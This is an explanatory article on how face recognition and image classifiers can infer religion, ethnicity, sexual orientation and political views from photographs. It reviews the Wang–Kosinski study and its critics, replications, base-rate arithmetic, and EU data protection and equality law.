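# Inferring protected characteristics from photographs: what face recognition and image analysis reveal, and what the law allows

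## How a photograph comes to reveal religion, ethnicity or sexuality

Software can estimate a person's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation from a photograph, or identify the person so that someone can look these traits up. Lawyers call such traits protected characteristics because the law forbids discrimination based on them. An inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from other data, whether or not it is correct. Many of the tools that infer such traits from pictures grew out of face recognition, which compares images of faces to judge whether they show the same person.

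Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the company Panoramic Research began work on computer face recognition in the mid-1960s. People marked points on a photograph by hand, and a computer compared 20 distances between them, such as the width of the mouth. Takeo Kanade automated the marking in his 1973 doctoral thesis. The present methods date from about 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on between 800 and 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people and got far better results on the standard tests. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the industry largely dropped its hand-built methods over the next decade.

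### From a face to a list of numbers

A face recognition program works in three steps. A detector finds the face, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network then turns the pixels into a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Finally, a comparator computes how close two templates are. It can treat each template as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and measure the angle between the arrows. For templates a and b, the cosine of that angle is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge.

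Developers convert the result of comparing two pictures into a similarity score on a scale of their own. Many of these scales run from 0 to 1, but the National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 19,000. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean there is a 90% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

The scores are useful because developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates for photographs of different people. They adjust it using many photographs of each of a large number of people, labelled by identity. Lighting, pose, expression and age should then make little difference.

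Verification compares two templates, as when a phone checks whether the face in front of it is its owner's. Identification compares the template of an unknown face with every template in a database, called a gallery, and returns the closest entries in order of similarity. Gallery entries usually include a name, a location or a web address, so a match reveals that information too. The best algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9% of searches among 12 million police mugshots, but accuracy drops sharply when the picture is blurred or taken from a bad angle. Operators can set a minimum similarity score for results. Without one, the program returns the closest entries even when the person is not in the gallery.

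Predicting a trait takes a different last step. A developer collects photographs of people whose trait is on record, computes their templates, and fits a formula that separates people with the trait from people without it. The simplest formula is a weighted sum. If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in a template, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that members of the group score high and everyone else scores low. The operator then picks a cut-off, and new people who score above it get the label. The classifier returns a score for any face, even if the trait doesn't affect how faces look. Assigning people to groups by bodily or behavioural measurements is called biometric categorisation, and it doesn't require knowing who they are.

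Face recognition templates contain much information that recognition does not need. For *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) ran two public photograph collections through two widely used networks, whose templates are lists of 128 and 512 numbers. They then trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from the templates and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They set a threshold of 90% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the attribute. Thirty-nine attributes exceeded the threshold across all the test pictures, and another 35 exceeded it on the half of the predictions in which the classifier was most confident. Hair colour, hairstyle, beards, glasses and make-up were among the easiest to predict, although training is supposed to make the networks insensitive to these features.

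The test was somewhat easier for the classifier because the researchers first discarded about half of the labels in one of the collections, mostly doubtful ones. Most of the attributes are also things a passer-by could see. Earlier studies had also inferred sex, age and race from templates, but whether a template holds anything about sexual orientation or politics is much more disputed and requires a different kind of test. Terhörst and colleagues caution that a classifier's failure to find a trait does not prove the trait is absent. A better classifier might find it, which matters when a vendor promises that its templates contain no information about ethnicity.

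### The face, the rest of the picture, and the name

The classifier described above uses only facial appearance. A company crops a portrait to the face, and the classifier, trained on labelled faces, categorises the person as South Asian.

Most photographs show more than a face, and viewers can also draw conclusions from clothing, symbols, companions and settings. For example, a viewer may conclude that a woman is Muslim because she wears a headscarf in her profile picture. The viewer may be a person or a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text as input and answers questions about them. Neither has to compute a face template. In *What is special category data?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, gives modes of dress as an example of how people infer religion or ethnicity from images. It also cautions that someone who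 posts that they are at a place of worship does not necessarily hold the belief. They may be a tourist or a wedding guest.

Identifying a person can reveal a trait that the photograph does not show. Suppose a camera photographs a man in a plain coat crossing a street. A search of a database of faces returns his name and the address of a web page that lists him as treasurer of a synagogue. The camera's location can also reveal a trait. If the camera is opposite a gay bar or a mosque, a name and a time are enough to record who went in.

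Each of these routes fails differently. A face classifier fails if the trait shows only weakly in faces, or not at all. Clothes mislead when people wear them for reasons unrelated to the trait. Identification fails when the software matches the wrong person, or matches the right person to an outdated record. A single system can also combine routes. A classifier trained on uncropped profile pictures may succeed because of jewellery and backgrounds while its maker attributes the success to faces, so anyone judging a system has to find out first what information it uses. This also matters legally, because sorting people by their clothing falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of biometric categorisation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

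### Why "it was public anyway" does not settle the matter

A common defence of these systems is that the photographs were already public. Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that surveillance can violate privacy even in public. She distinguishes privacy from secrecy. People share information about themselves all day, usually willingly, but they expect it to be passed on only in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom won't mind if the doctor tells a specialist, but has good reason to object if the doctor sells the information to an advertiser.

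*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) breaks such expectations into five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, a woman might put a picture on her profile so that friends and colleagues will recognise her, and a company might copy it and infer her religion. The information is still about her, but calling the picture "public" hides three changes. The recipient is now a company she has never heard of, the information is a belief rather than a likeness, and the terms are different because she does not know the company is looking.

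Defenders of such inferences say that a company that lawfully holds data may draw whatever conclusions it likes from it, and in the United States they invoke the constitutional protection of free speech. Nissenbaum answers that this argument assumes the rules for the raw data also govern whatever anyone can derive from it. Suppose the accepted norm is that a social network learns a user's sexual orientation only if the user states it. Inferring it from the user's other posts then breaches the norm, even if the network obtained those posts properly.

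She accepts that a new practice may breach an old norm and still be better, so judging it means weighing the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She also admits that established norms may only reflect what powerful people prefer. The theory gives less guidance where expectations have not settled, and people disagree about what a profile picture is for. But when advertisers target people by predicted sexual orientation, the risk to the person in the picture seems clearly to outweigh the benefit of a better-aimed advertisement.

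The risk grows when one party collects many photographs of the same person. Photographs of someone outside a church on forty Sundays reveal far more about their religion than a single photograph, which means little. Face recognition makes such collections possible, because similar face templates link pictures that different people took in different places and never meant to combine.

People can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password. The National Academies describe a demonstration in which many recent algorithms found a man's old photograph among 12 million others by searching with pictures taken 2 to 19 years later. A picture posted at 20 may still identify someone at 39. Deleting the picture and keeping only the face template helps less than it might seem, because someone who obtains the template can, with some difficulty, rebuild an image that resembles the face.

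Wrong guesses also do harm. In *The problem(s) with facial recognition*, Chris Seary (2026) describes how a worker in a British shop called a young woman a thief after a system called Facewatch mismatched her face. Staff searched her bag, made her leave and told her that every other shop using the system would refuse her too. The company later apologised by letter. In the United States, Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police relied on a false match in a cheque fraud case, although she had evidence that she was elsewhere at the time.

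A mistake about a trait can harm someone in much the same way as these mistakes about identity, because other people act on the label. If software labels a man gay, he may lose his family's support, or be imprisoned in a country that punishes homosexuality, whether or not he is gay. He may also find a false label harder to refute than a false accusation of theft, because it is not clear what evidence would count against it.

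### What data protection law and equality law each cover

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing especially sensitive data, known as special category data, unless an exception applies. These data include any that reveal a person's race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely, health data, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. Under the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only if it undergoes specific technical processing, such as computing a face template.

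Equality law has a different list. Four EU directives, which member states must write into their own law, protect people on six grounds, and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024), in *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, show that the protection varies with the setting. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, compare the two lists directly. Put together, the rules look like this:

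| Trait or data | Special category data under the GDPR | EU directives: employment | EU directives: goods and services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes | No |
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | Yes | No | No |
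| Trade union membership | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic data | Yes | No | No |
| Biometric data for unique identification | Yes | No | No |

Sex and age are the characteristics people most often mistake for Article 9 data. Even Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues mention age in passing as Article 9 data, but the article does not list either one by name. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius allow that a broad reading could sometimes cover sex or age as health, genetic or biometric data.

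The GDPR restricts the handling of data before any unequal treatment occurs, while equality law applies to the treatment itself, whether or not the organisation meant to discriminate. A hotel that turns guests away for their ethnic origin breaks rules based on the EU directives. Guests turned away for being gay have to rely on national law, which in many countries goes further than the directives. Dutch law, for example, also covers political conviction.

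### An invented advertising firm

Suppose an advertising firm in an EU country copies profile photographs from social networks without asking or telling the people in them. It takes only photographs that anyone can view without logging in. Its software crops each picture to the face and computes a template. The firm has trained a classifier on people who state their religion and sexual orientation on their profiles, and uses it to predict both for everyone else. It stores the predictions with the web address of each account but does not try to find out who holds the account. Advertisers pay it to reach, say, accounts labelled "gay" or "Muslim". The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, as summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, use a very similar example, in which a system infers sexual orientation from photographs to target advertising.

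In one variant, the firm sorts people only by hair colour and sells the result to a maker of hair dye. It collects the same pictures and computes the same templates. This is technically plausible, since hair colour was among the attributes that Terhörst and colleagues could most easily infer from templates. The firm predicts neither religion nor sexual orientation, but it could start doing so later without collecting new photographs.

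A firm that predicts religion and sexual orientation from face templates could also identify people by name. It would compare each template with a gallery of named photographs from company websites and news pages, and store the name beside the predictions. It could then search for records under that name, such as a parish newsletter, which may confirm or contradict the predictions. If the face match is wrong, those records would be about someone else.

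## Testing what a face alone reveals about sexual orientation and political views

In the autumn of 2017 Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University's business school, and his colleague Yilun Wang announced that they had trained a classifier to tell gay people from straight people in photographs. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the study, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, in 2018. The American gay rights organisations Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD had already called it junk science.

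Most of the argument since then has been about whether the classifier learned differences in the faces themselves or only in how people groom and photograph themselves. A classifier that depends on self-presentation could work on profile pictures but fail on passport photographs.

### A classifier trained on dating profiles

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website, all of white people who described themselves as gay or straight. They excluded bisexual people. They cropped the pictures to the face and computed templates with VGG-Face, a network already trained to recognise celebrities. Then they fitted separate classifiers for men and women, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the template, as described earlier. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the sum s into an estimated probability that the person is gay.

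The researchers reported the results as an AUC (area under the curve). For men, this is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing yields 50% and perfect separation 100%. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women. With five, it rose to 91% and 83%, since averaging the scores of several pictures evens out odd lighting or a passing expression. Human judges shown single photographs reached only 61% for men and 54% for women.

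Wang and Kosinski also tried a classifier that had no access to colour or texture. A program marked points on each face, and the classifier used only the distances between them. With five photographs per person, it reached 85% for men and 70% for women. The outline of the face alone gave 75% and 63%. The researchers considered this result important because people can't easily change the outline of their face.

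### Glasses, make-up and camera angles

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked at Google, and Alexander Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, offered a more ordinary explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published, the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow while the lesbian did not, and the gay man had visible glasses.

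They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions to find out whether such differences exist outside one dating site. Straight women did wear more eyeshadow. Gay men and women wore glasses more often, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Men attracted to women were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among men under 31.

The three critics then tried to distinguish lesbian from straight women using survey answers instead of photographs. Their simplest rule compares one lesbian and one straight woman. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, the rule labels her as straight. Otherwise it chooses at random. This is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raises the figure to 70%, almost exactly what Wang and Kosinski got for women from one photograph.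 The groups also differ physically, in height, but guessing that the taller woman is the lesbian is right only 51% of the time.

The comparison shows that presentation carries enough information to explain the classifier's result for women, though the classifier may not have used it. The critics gave no equivalent figure for men, for whom the classifier did better.

In *Author Note*, a set of replies to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang agree that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but argue that the classifier relied mainly on fixed features. VGG-Face was trained to recognize people, which they say should have made it ignore whatever changes from one picture of a person to the next. The classifier also did about as well on Facebook pictures, and tests of which parts of the picture mattered suggested that it used the face, not the background.

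The argument from training is weak, because templates still record temporary features. Terhörst and colleagues could predict beards, glasses and make-up from the templates of networks other than VGG-Face. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, could tell happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time using VGG-Face's own templates. The Facebook test doesn't settle much either, because people choose their own pictures on Facebook too. In an early experiment, human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures on social media, but with only 52% accuracy when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

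Researchers disagree even about whether people can judge sexual orientation from a face. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people did no better than chance once the researchers controlled lighting, pose, glasses and make-up. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences in tests*, a reply to one such study, counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people guessed better than chance from faces or parts of faces.

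### The same experiment with new photographs

John Leuner repeated the experiment for his master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study* (2018), using 20,910 dating-site photographs of people aged 18 to 35 from many countries. The classifier again did better than chance, but this time it did better on women (AUC of 77%) than on men (68%). He suspects the difference arose because his sample of straight women included some transgender women.

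Leuner also ran a new test, shrinking each cropped picture to five by five pixels, which leaves 25 patches of colour and no information about the shape of the eyes, nose or jaw. A classifier fitted to those patches still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. The table compares the results for one photograph per person.

| What the guess is based on | Study | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
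| Face template | Wang and Kosinski | 81% | 71% |
| Human judgement | Wang and Kosinski | 61% | 54% |
| Face template | Leuner | 68% | 77% |
| Distances between points on the face | Leuner | 62% | 72% |
| 25 patches of colour | Leuner | 63% | 72% |
| Seven survey answers, no photograph | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | not given | 70% |

In Leuner's data, blurred colour was as informative as the shape of the face. The colours could come from skin, make-up, lighting or the strip of background around the head. When he reduced each picture to a single pixel, the classifier did barely better than chance.

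Some of his other checks weaken the critics' case. He refitted the men's classifier on a sample in which exactly half of each group had facial hair, and the AUC stayed at about 67%. It also stayed there when he balanced the groups for glasses. Facial hair and glasses therefore can't explain much of the result for men, at least not on their own. He also found hardly any connection between sexual orientation and the angle of the head. The largest correlation was 0.16 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), for gay men tilting their heads sideways.

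Another of Leuner's checks is weaker evidence than it seems. The three critics had each taken two photographs of themselves, one to look stereotypically straight and one to look stereotypically gay, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the camera angle. Leuner ran the six pictures through his three classifiers, and each classifier gave the same label to both pictures of each person. He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 512. That figure assumes that the classifiers err independently, but all three judged the same pictures. Leuner also notes that the lighting, backgrounds and clothes were similar. In any case, a recognition network should produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person, whatever the classifier's label depends on.

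The source of the photographs is a larger problem. Leuner downloaded all the straight people's pictures from one general dating site, but 90% of the gay men's from a site for gay men only and 93% of the gay women's from a site for gay women only. If the sites process pictures differently, or attract people from different countries, a classifier can score well by telling the sites apart. Balancing beards and glasses would not remove these differences. Wang and Kosinski avoided this by using a single dating site, but anyone who examines a commercial classifier should ask where each group's photographs came from.

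Kosinski and Wang list a second successful replication, by Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) attributes the effect to self-presentation in its title. It supports both the claim that self-posted pictures reveal sexual orientation and the critics' account of how they do so. In his doctoral dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?*, Wang (2022) lists "shortcut learning" among the problems he met in his research on AI tools, meaning that a model succeeds by using a convenient cue in its data instead of the one its makers intended.

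### Doubts about the original data

Wang and Kosinski did not name the dating site. In *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a critic called this probably the paper's biggest fault. Kosinski had told *The Economist* that the omission was deliberate. Leuner likewise kept his sources secret to protect the people in the pictures. The secrecy is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot collect the same pictures again and check the labels.

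Outsiders can still check the processed data, which Wang and Kosinski posted online. In a later post, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman passes on an analysis from an anonymous psychologist. Wang and Kosinski had discarded about half of their pictures to make the groups similar in size and age, partly by removing people at random. The psychologist's collaborator repeated this procedure on five million shuffles of the posted data. Every run left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, but the article reports 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians. After one shuffle of a later version of the data, every AUC was below 57%.

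The psychologist concludes that someone manipulated the data. Gelman agrees that the dataset can't have come about quite as the authors described, but he didn't run the code himself and doubts that manipulation is the only explanation. According to notes in the posted code, the authors removed some variables, reordered the numbers in the templates and added a little random noise to protect the people in the pictures. Gelman thinks the discrepancies are too large for these changes to explain.

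The fall to 57% is so steep that the re-analysis may also contain an error. If the shuffling mismatched the labels and templates, any classifier would score close to 50%. Until someone resolves this, the 81% and 91% figures deserve less trust than the general finding, which Leuner reproduced with his own set of pictures.

### The hormone explanation

Wang and Kosinski connected their results to the prenatal hormone theory of sexual orientation. According to this theory, male hormones (androgens) shape both the brain and the face before birth, and gay men received less of them than other men, while lesbians received more than other women. If so, gay men should tend to have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. The average faces fitted this prediction, with the gay men having narrower jaws, longer noses, larger foreheads and less facial hair than the straight men.

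Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have another explanation for each of these differences. In their survey, men in their forties who are attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men. This suggests that the facial hair difference comes from fashion, because a hormonal effect from before birth should not disappear by that age. Wang and Kosinski had linked the darker skin of the average straight man to testosterone, but straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors. The jaw and forehead differences may come from camera angle. A camera held slightly below the face enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and the critics suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above.

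Leuner's measurements give this last idea only weak support. The correlation between sexual orientation and the upward or downward angle of the head was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. However, he had already discarded pictures with a tilt of more than ten degrees, and he points out that several small differences in angle could add up. His results also give little support to the hormone theory. If hormones had reshaped gay people's jaws, the outline of the face should have predicted orientation well, as it did in the original study, where it was at least as good a predictor as any other part of the face. In Leuner's study it was one of the worst predictors, and the eyes were the best.

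Wang and Kosinski's own figures also suggest that femininity and masculinity play a small part. They tried to identify gay people with a model they had trained only to tell men from women. It scored 57% for gay men and 58% for lesbians, far below the main classifier.

In their replies, Kosinski and Wang say that they never set out to test the hormone theory and that their findings don't prove it. But they also call the findings' agreement with the theory perhaps the most important reason to believe that the classifier found real facial differences. The agreement doesn't support that conclusion, because the theory, as they describe it, predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as gender-atypical faces. The findings would fit the theory equally well if the classifier had learned only grooming. Other researchers have linked nose and forehead shape to sexual orientation, and the theory may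 be right, but the dating-site pictures add little evidence for it.

### Political views from a million profile pictures

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied the same approach to politics with far more people. He used profile pictures of 1,085,795 users of Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had stated their political views. He computed templates with VGGFace2, a newer recognition network, and fitted a similar classifier.

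The AUC for predicting political orientation was 72% for American dating-site users and within two points of that for the other groups. A classifier fitted to one group also worked on the others, averaging 68%. People correctly pick the conservative from a pair of faces about 55% of the time, and accuracy with a 100-question personality questionnaire was 66%.

Age, ethnicity and sex explain part of this result, because they usually show in a face, and older people, white people and men in the United States lean conservative. When Kosinski repeated the test on pairs matched on all three, the AUC fell only to between 65% and 71%, depending on the group. He also tested the cues he could name. Head direction gave 58%, emotional expression 57%, and glasses and facial hair barely more than chance. Together they reached 59%, so most of what the classifier used remained unexplained.

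The task was easier than the one a company would face. Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, who called themselves centrists, picked some other label or didn't know, so the classifier only had to tell liberals from conservatives. He cautions that the two groups need not have innately different faces, since better measurements of grooming and expression might explain the whole effect. He thinks this hardly matters for privacy, because few people could keep up a different expression or head position in every picture, even if they knew which expressions and positions revealed their politics.

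Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, ran an independent test on some 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. They retrained an image network to classify the candidates as left or right, and it was correct for 65% of the men. The researchers then checked which parts of the pictures it relied on and found that much of the information came from shirt collars that the cropping had left in. After they cropped the men's pictures more tightly, accuracy fell to 61%, the same as for women. On members of the Danish parliament, the networks were correct for 61% of the women and 57% of the men.

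These figures are shares of people labelled correctly, so they are not directly comparable with Kosinski's AUC. But Kosinski also used square crops around the face, and the collars show how easily something other than the face can affect a result attributed to the face.

### Portraits without make-up, beards or smiles

Researchers can separate faces from how people present themselves by taking the photographs themselves. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, used portraits of 591 people recruited at a private American university. The participants put on black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, pulled back their hair and shaved if necessary. They wiped off make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. Then they sat upright with relaxed faces and looked straight into the camera. They had answered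 five questions about their politics, which gave each of them a score from conservative to liberal.

The researchers removed from these scores whatever age, sex and ethnicity could predict. They then predicted each person's score from the face template, using a formula fitted to everyone else. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22. Age, sex and ethnicity alone gave a correlation of 0.23, and combining them with the face gave 0.31.

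A correlation of 0.22 means that the face accounted for roughly 5% of the differences in political views (0.22 squared is about 0.05). Kosinski and colleagues compare this correlation to that of job interviews, which predict job success with a correlation of 0.20. They also convert the earlier study's AUC of 72% into a correlation of 0.38. By the same conversion, 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 62%. The signal remained after the removal of make-up, beards, smiles and differences in camera angle, but it was much weaker than in the earlier study. Kosinski and colleagues attribute the drop partly to these controls and partly to having far fewer people for training.

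According to the abstract, human raters did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.21. That figure is for the averaged judgements of 11 raters, on the 145 faces that had that many. Single raters performed at chance, with a correlation of 0.02. The researchers tried every group size from 1 to 15, and 0.21 was the highest value. With 12 raters, the correlation fell to 0.16 on 94 faces and was no longer statistically significant. The human result is therefore fragile, and it doesn't mean that a person can see someone's politics in their face.

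In a more impressive test, the researchers applied the formula from the laboratory portraits, without retraining it, to official photographs of 3,401 members of the American, British and Canadian legislatures. The formula could hardly have learned habits of self-presentation from the laboratory portraits, because they didn't show any. It still predicted party, with a correlation of 0.13, or an AUC of about 57%. For British politicians the correlation was only 0.08. Voters and parties may prefer certain looks, so politicians' faces could differ by party even if their voters' faces do not.

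This is the best evidence so far that a bare face contains some information about political views, though it is less clear what that information is. The one measurable difference the researchers found was that liberals tended to have smaller lower faces, with a correlation of 0.14. They propose several mechanisms. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes dominant, genes may affect both face and outlook, and habits such as drinking or sunbathing leave marks on the skin.

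Some signs of grooming may also have remained in the photographs. The formula relied partly on the eyebrows, and a face wipe doesn't undo plucking. The researchers recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not. The results were similar among the 436 people recorded as "Caucasian", but that category is broad, and people of, say, Italian and Swedish descent may differ in both looks and politics.

None of the experiments on sexual orientation described above tested a classifier this way. It is still unknown whether software can infer anything about sexual orientation from a face without make-up, a beard or a smile, and the political result doesn't answer that question.

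### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy, the practice of reading people's character from their faces, goes back to antiquity. Scientists today reject it as a pseudo-science steeped in superstition and racism. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that each age revives it with its newest methods, using anthropology and psychology in the 19th century and AI now. They cite two computer scientists in China who claimed to recognise criminals from identity photographs with nearly 90% accuracy, and start-ups that offer to profile people's character from pictures.

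Leuner reports that Todorov calls face reading by AI "morally abhorrent" and fears that even discussing it could encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not it works. Leuner adds that believing a state can do this is enough to frighten the people it might target. He recalls that zoologists at Stellenbosch University in South Africa measured the bodies of 133 "coloured" men in 1937, and that their work later helped the apartheid state treat "coloured" people as a separate race.

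Kosinski and Wang answer that they issued a warning and did not build a tool. They say they used free software and standard methods, so they gave nothing new to anyone who wants to expose gay people. They add that companies had already applied for patents on inferring traits from faces, and that the people at risk deserved to know. They call the theories of physiognomy racist and unscientific, but say that some of its claims may have been right by accident, including the claim that character shows in the face to some extent.

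Kosinski and Wang say that the threat to privacy would remain even if the classifier had learned only grooming and fashion. That seems right for profile pictures, in which case the warning doesn't depend on the claim that sexual orientation shows in the structure of the face. Critics call that claim physiognomy, and it has the weakest evidence. Overstating it can also help vendors, who can quote 91% in a sales brochure as easily as a campaigner can quote it in a warning. A commenter under Gelman's later post objects that queer artists and organisations, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been studying the danger before two outsiders announced it to them.

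### Why most of the people flagged may not belong to the group

Even if the classifier works as well as its makers say, its AUC describes comparisons between one member of the group and one non-member, not the share of people it labels correctly. Real populations don't come in such pairs. For the people affected, the important figure is the share of those flagged who actually belong to the group. This depends heavily on the base rate, which is the group's share of the population.

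Take a population of 1,000,000 with a base rate of 5%, and a classifier that is right for 80% of members and 80% of non-members. There are 50,000 members, and it flags 40,000 of them. There are 950,000 non-members, and it wrongly flags 20% of them, which is 190,000 people. Of the 230,000 people flagged, only 17% belong to the group. In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of members labelled correctly and u the share of non-members labelled correctly, then

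share of flagged people who belong = bt / (bt + (1 − b)(1 − u)).

An operator who wants fewer mistakes can raise the cut-off. The next table shows the effect, assuming that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width.

| Non-members labelled correctly | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged who belong | Members missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
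| 80% | 40,000 | 190,000 | 17% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 25,800 | 47,500 | 35% | 24,200 |
| 99% | 13,000 | 9,500 | 58% | 37,000 |

With the strictest of these cut-offs the label is right more often than not, but the classifier misses nearly three quarters of the group.

Even this estimate is too favorable. Under the same assumption, a classifier with an AUC of 81%, the figure for men with one photograph, can correctly label only about 73% of each group. At a base rate of 5%, about 13% of the people it flags would belong to the target group.

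Kosinski and Wang illustrate their best result, the AUC of 91% from five photographs per man, with an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. The 100 men with the highest scores included 47 gay men, the top 30 included 23, and the top 10 included nine. A search for a few likely targets can therefore be fairly accurate even when labelling a whole population is not. This accuracy depends on having five usable pictures of each man and on new pictures resembling the ones used for training.

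Kosinski and Wang themselves blur the difference between the two measures when they concede to a critic that calling everyone straight would be right about 93% of the time and their classifier only 91%. The 93% is a share of correct labels but the 91% is an AUC, so they can't be compared directly. They also compare their result with the accuracy of mammograms, but a woman with a suspicious mammogram goes on to further tests, and no such test exists for sexual orientation.

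People who read the labels are likely to forget the base rate too. In an experiment Leuner describes, website users who judged strangers' sexual orientation from photographs guessed "heterosexual" only 60% of the time, although people in a survey had estimated that 90% of the population is heterosexual.

The arithmetic is different for politics because liberals and conservatives are often groups of similar size. If each made up half of a population, a classifier as good as the one for the laboratory portraits would be correct for roughly 59% of the people it labels conservative, compared with 50% for guessing. That improvement is nearly useless for judging one person, but Kosinski points out that small advantages can matter when a campaign applies them to millions of voters.

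A classifier with a low success rate can still be valuable to its owner. The invented advertising firm could tell clients that people on its "gay" list are more than three times as likely to be gay as people picked at random (17% versus 5%). An advertiser might pay for that and accept that the other 83% of its advertisements would be wasted.

Being on the list can harm people whether or not their label is correct. The 40,000 whom the firm labels correctly lose control over who knows their sexual orientation. Leuner counted at least eight countries in 2018 where homosexuality or homosexual acts could carry the death penalty, and he mentions "corrective" rape in South Africa. The 190,000 whom the firm labels wrongly face the same risks, because people who see the label can't tell whether it is correct. A stricter cut-off makes both groups smaller, but it may make things worse for those still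 on the list, because readers have more reason to believe it.

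## Judging ethnicity classifiers and their use in surveillance

A face carries more information about ethnicity than about sexual orientation or politics, because ancestry affects skin, hair and the shape of the features. But ethnicity labels are less reliable. People in the dating-site studies had stated their own orientation, whereas ethnicity labels usually come from strangers who looked at a photograph and chose from a preset list of categories.

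*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) notes that people often use "race" and "ethnicity" interchangeably. It defines race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarities. An Asian immigrant in Latin America, for example, may be Latino by ethnicity, but a photograph of the face shows only physical traits.

The categories also depend on who wants them. FairFace, a collection of photographs for training and testing classifiers, has seven groups adapted from the US census and none for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. In 2020 the Chinese camera maker Tiandy offered programmers a different list: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". The Tiandy example comes from *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by a staff member of IPVM, an American firm that researches the surveillance industry.

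### How FairFace got its labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace collection because most faces in the existing public ones were white. They gathered 108,501 pictures, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They started from the census categories, then divided Asians into several groups, added Middle Eastern people and treated Latino as a race. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of either group.

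Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged the race, sex and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more judged the face, and the researchers discarded the picture if those three did not agree either. The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand every picture on which it disagreed with the workers. Nobody asked the people in the photographs to describe themselves, and this check would have missed any mistake that the workers and the classifier shared.

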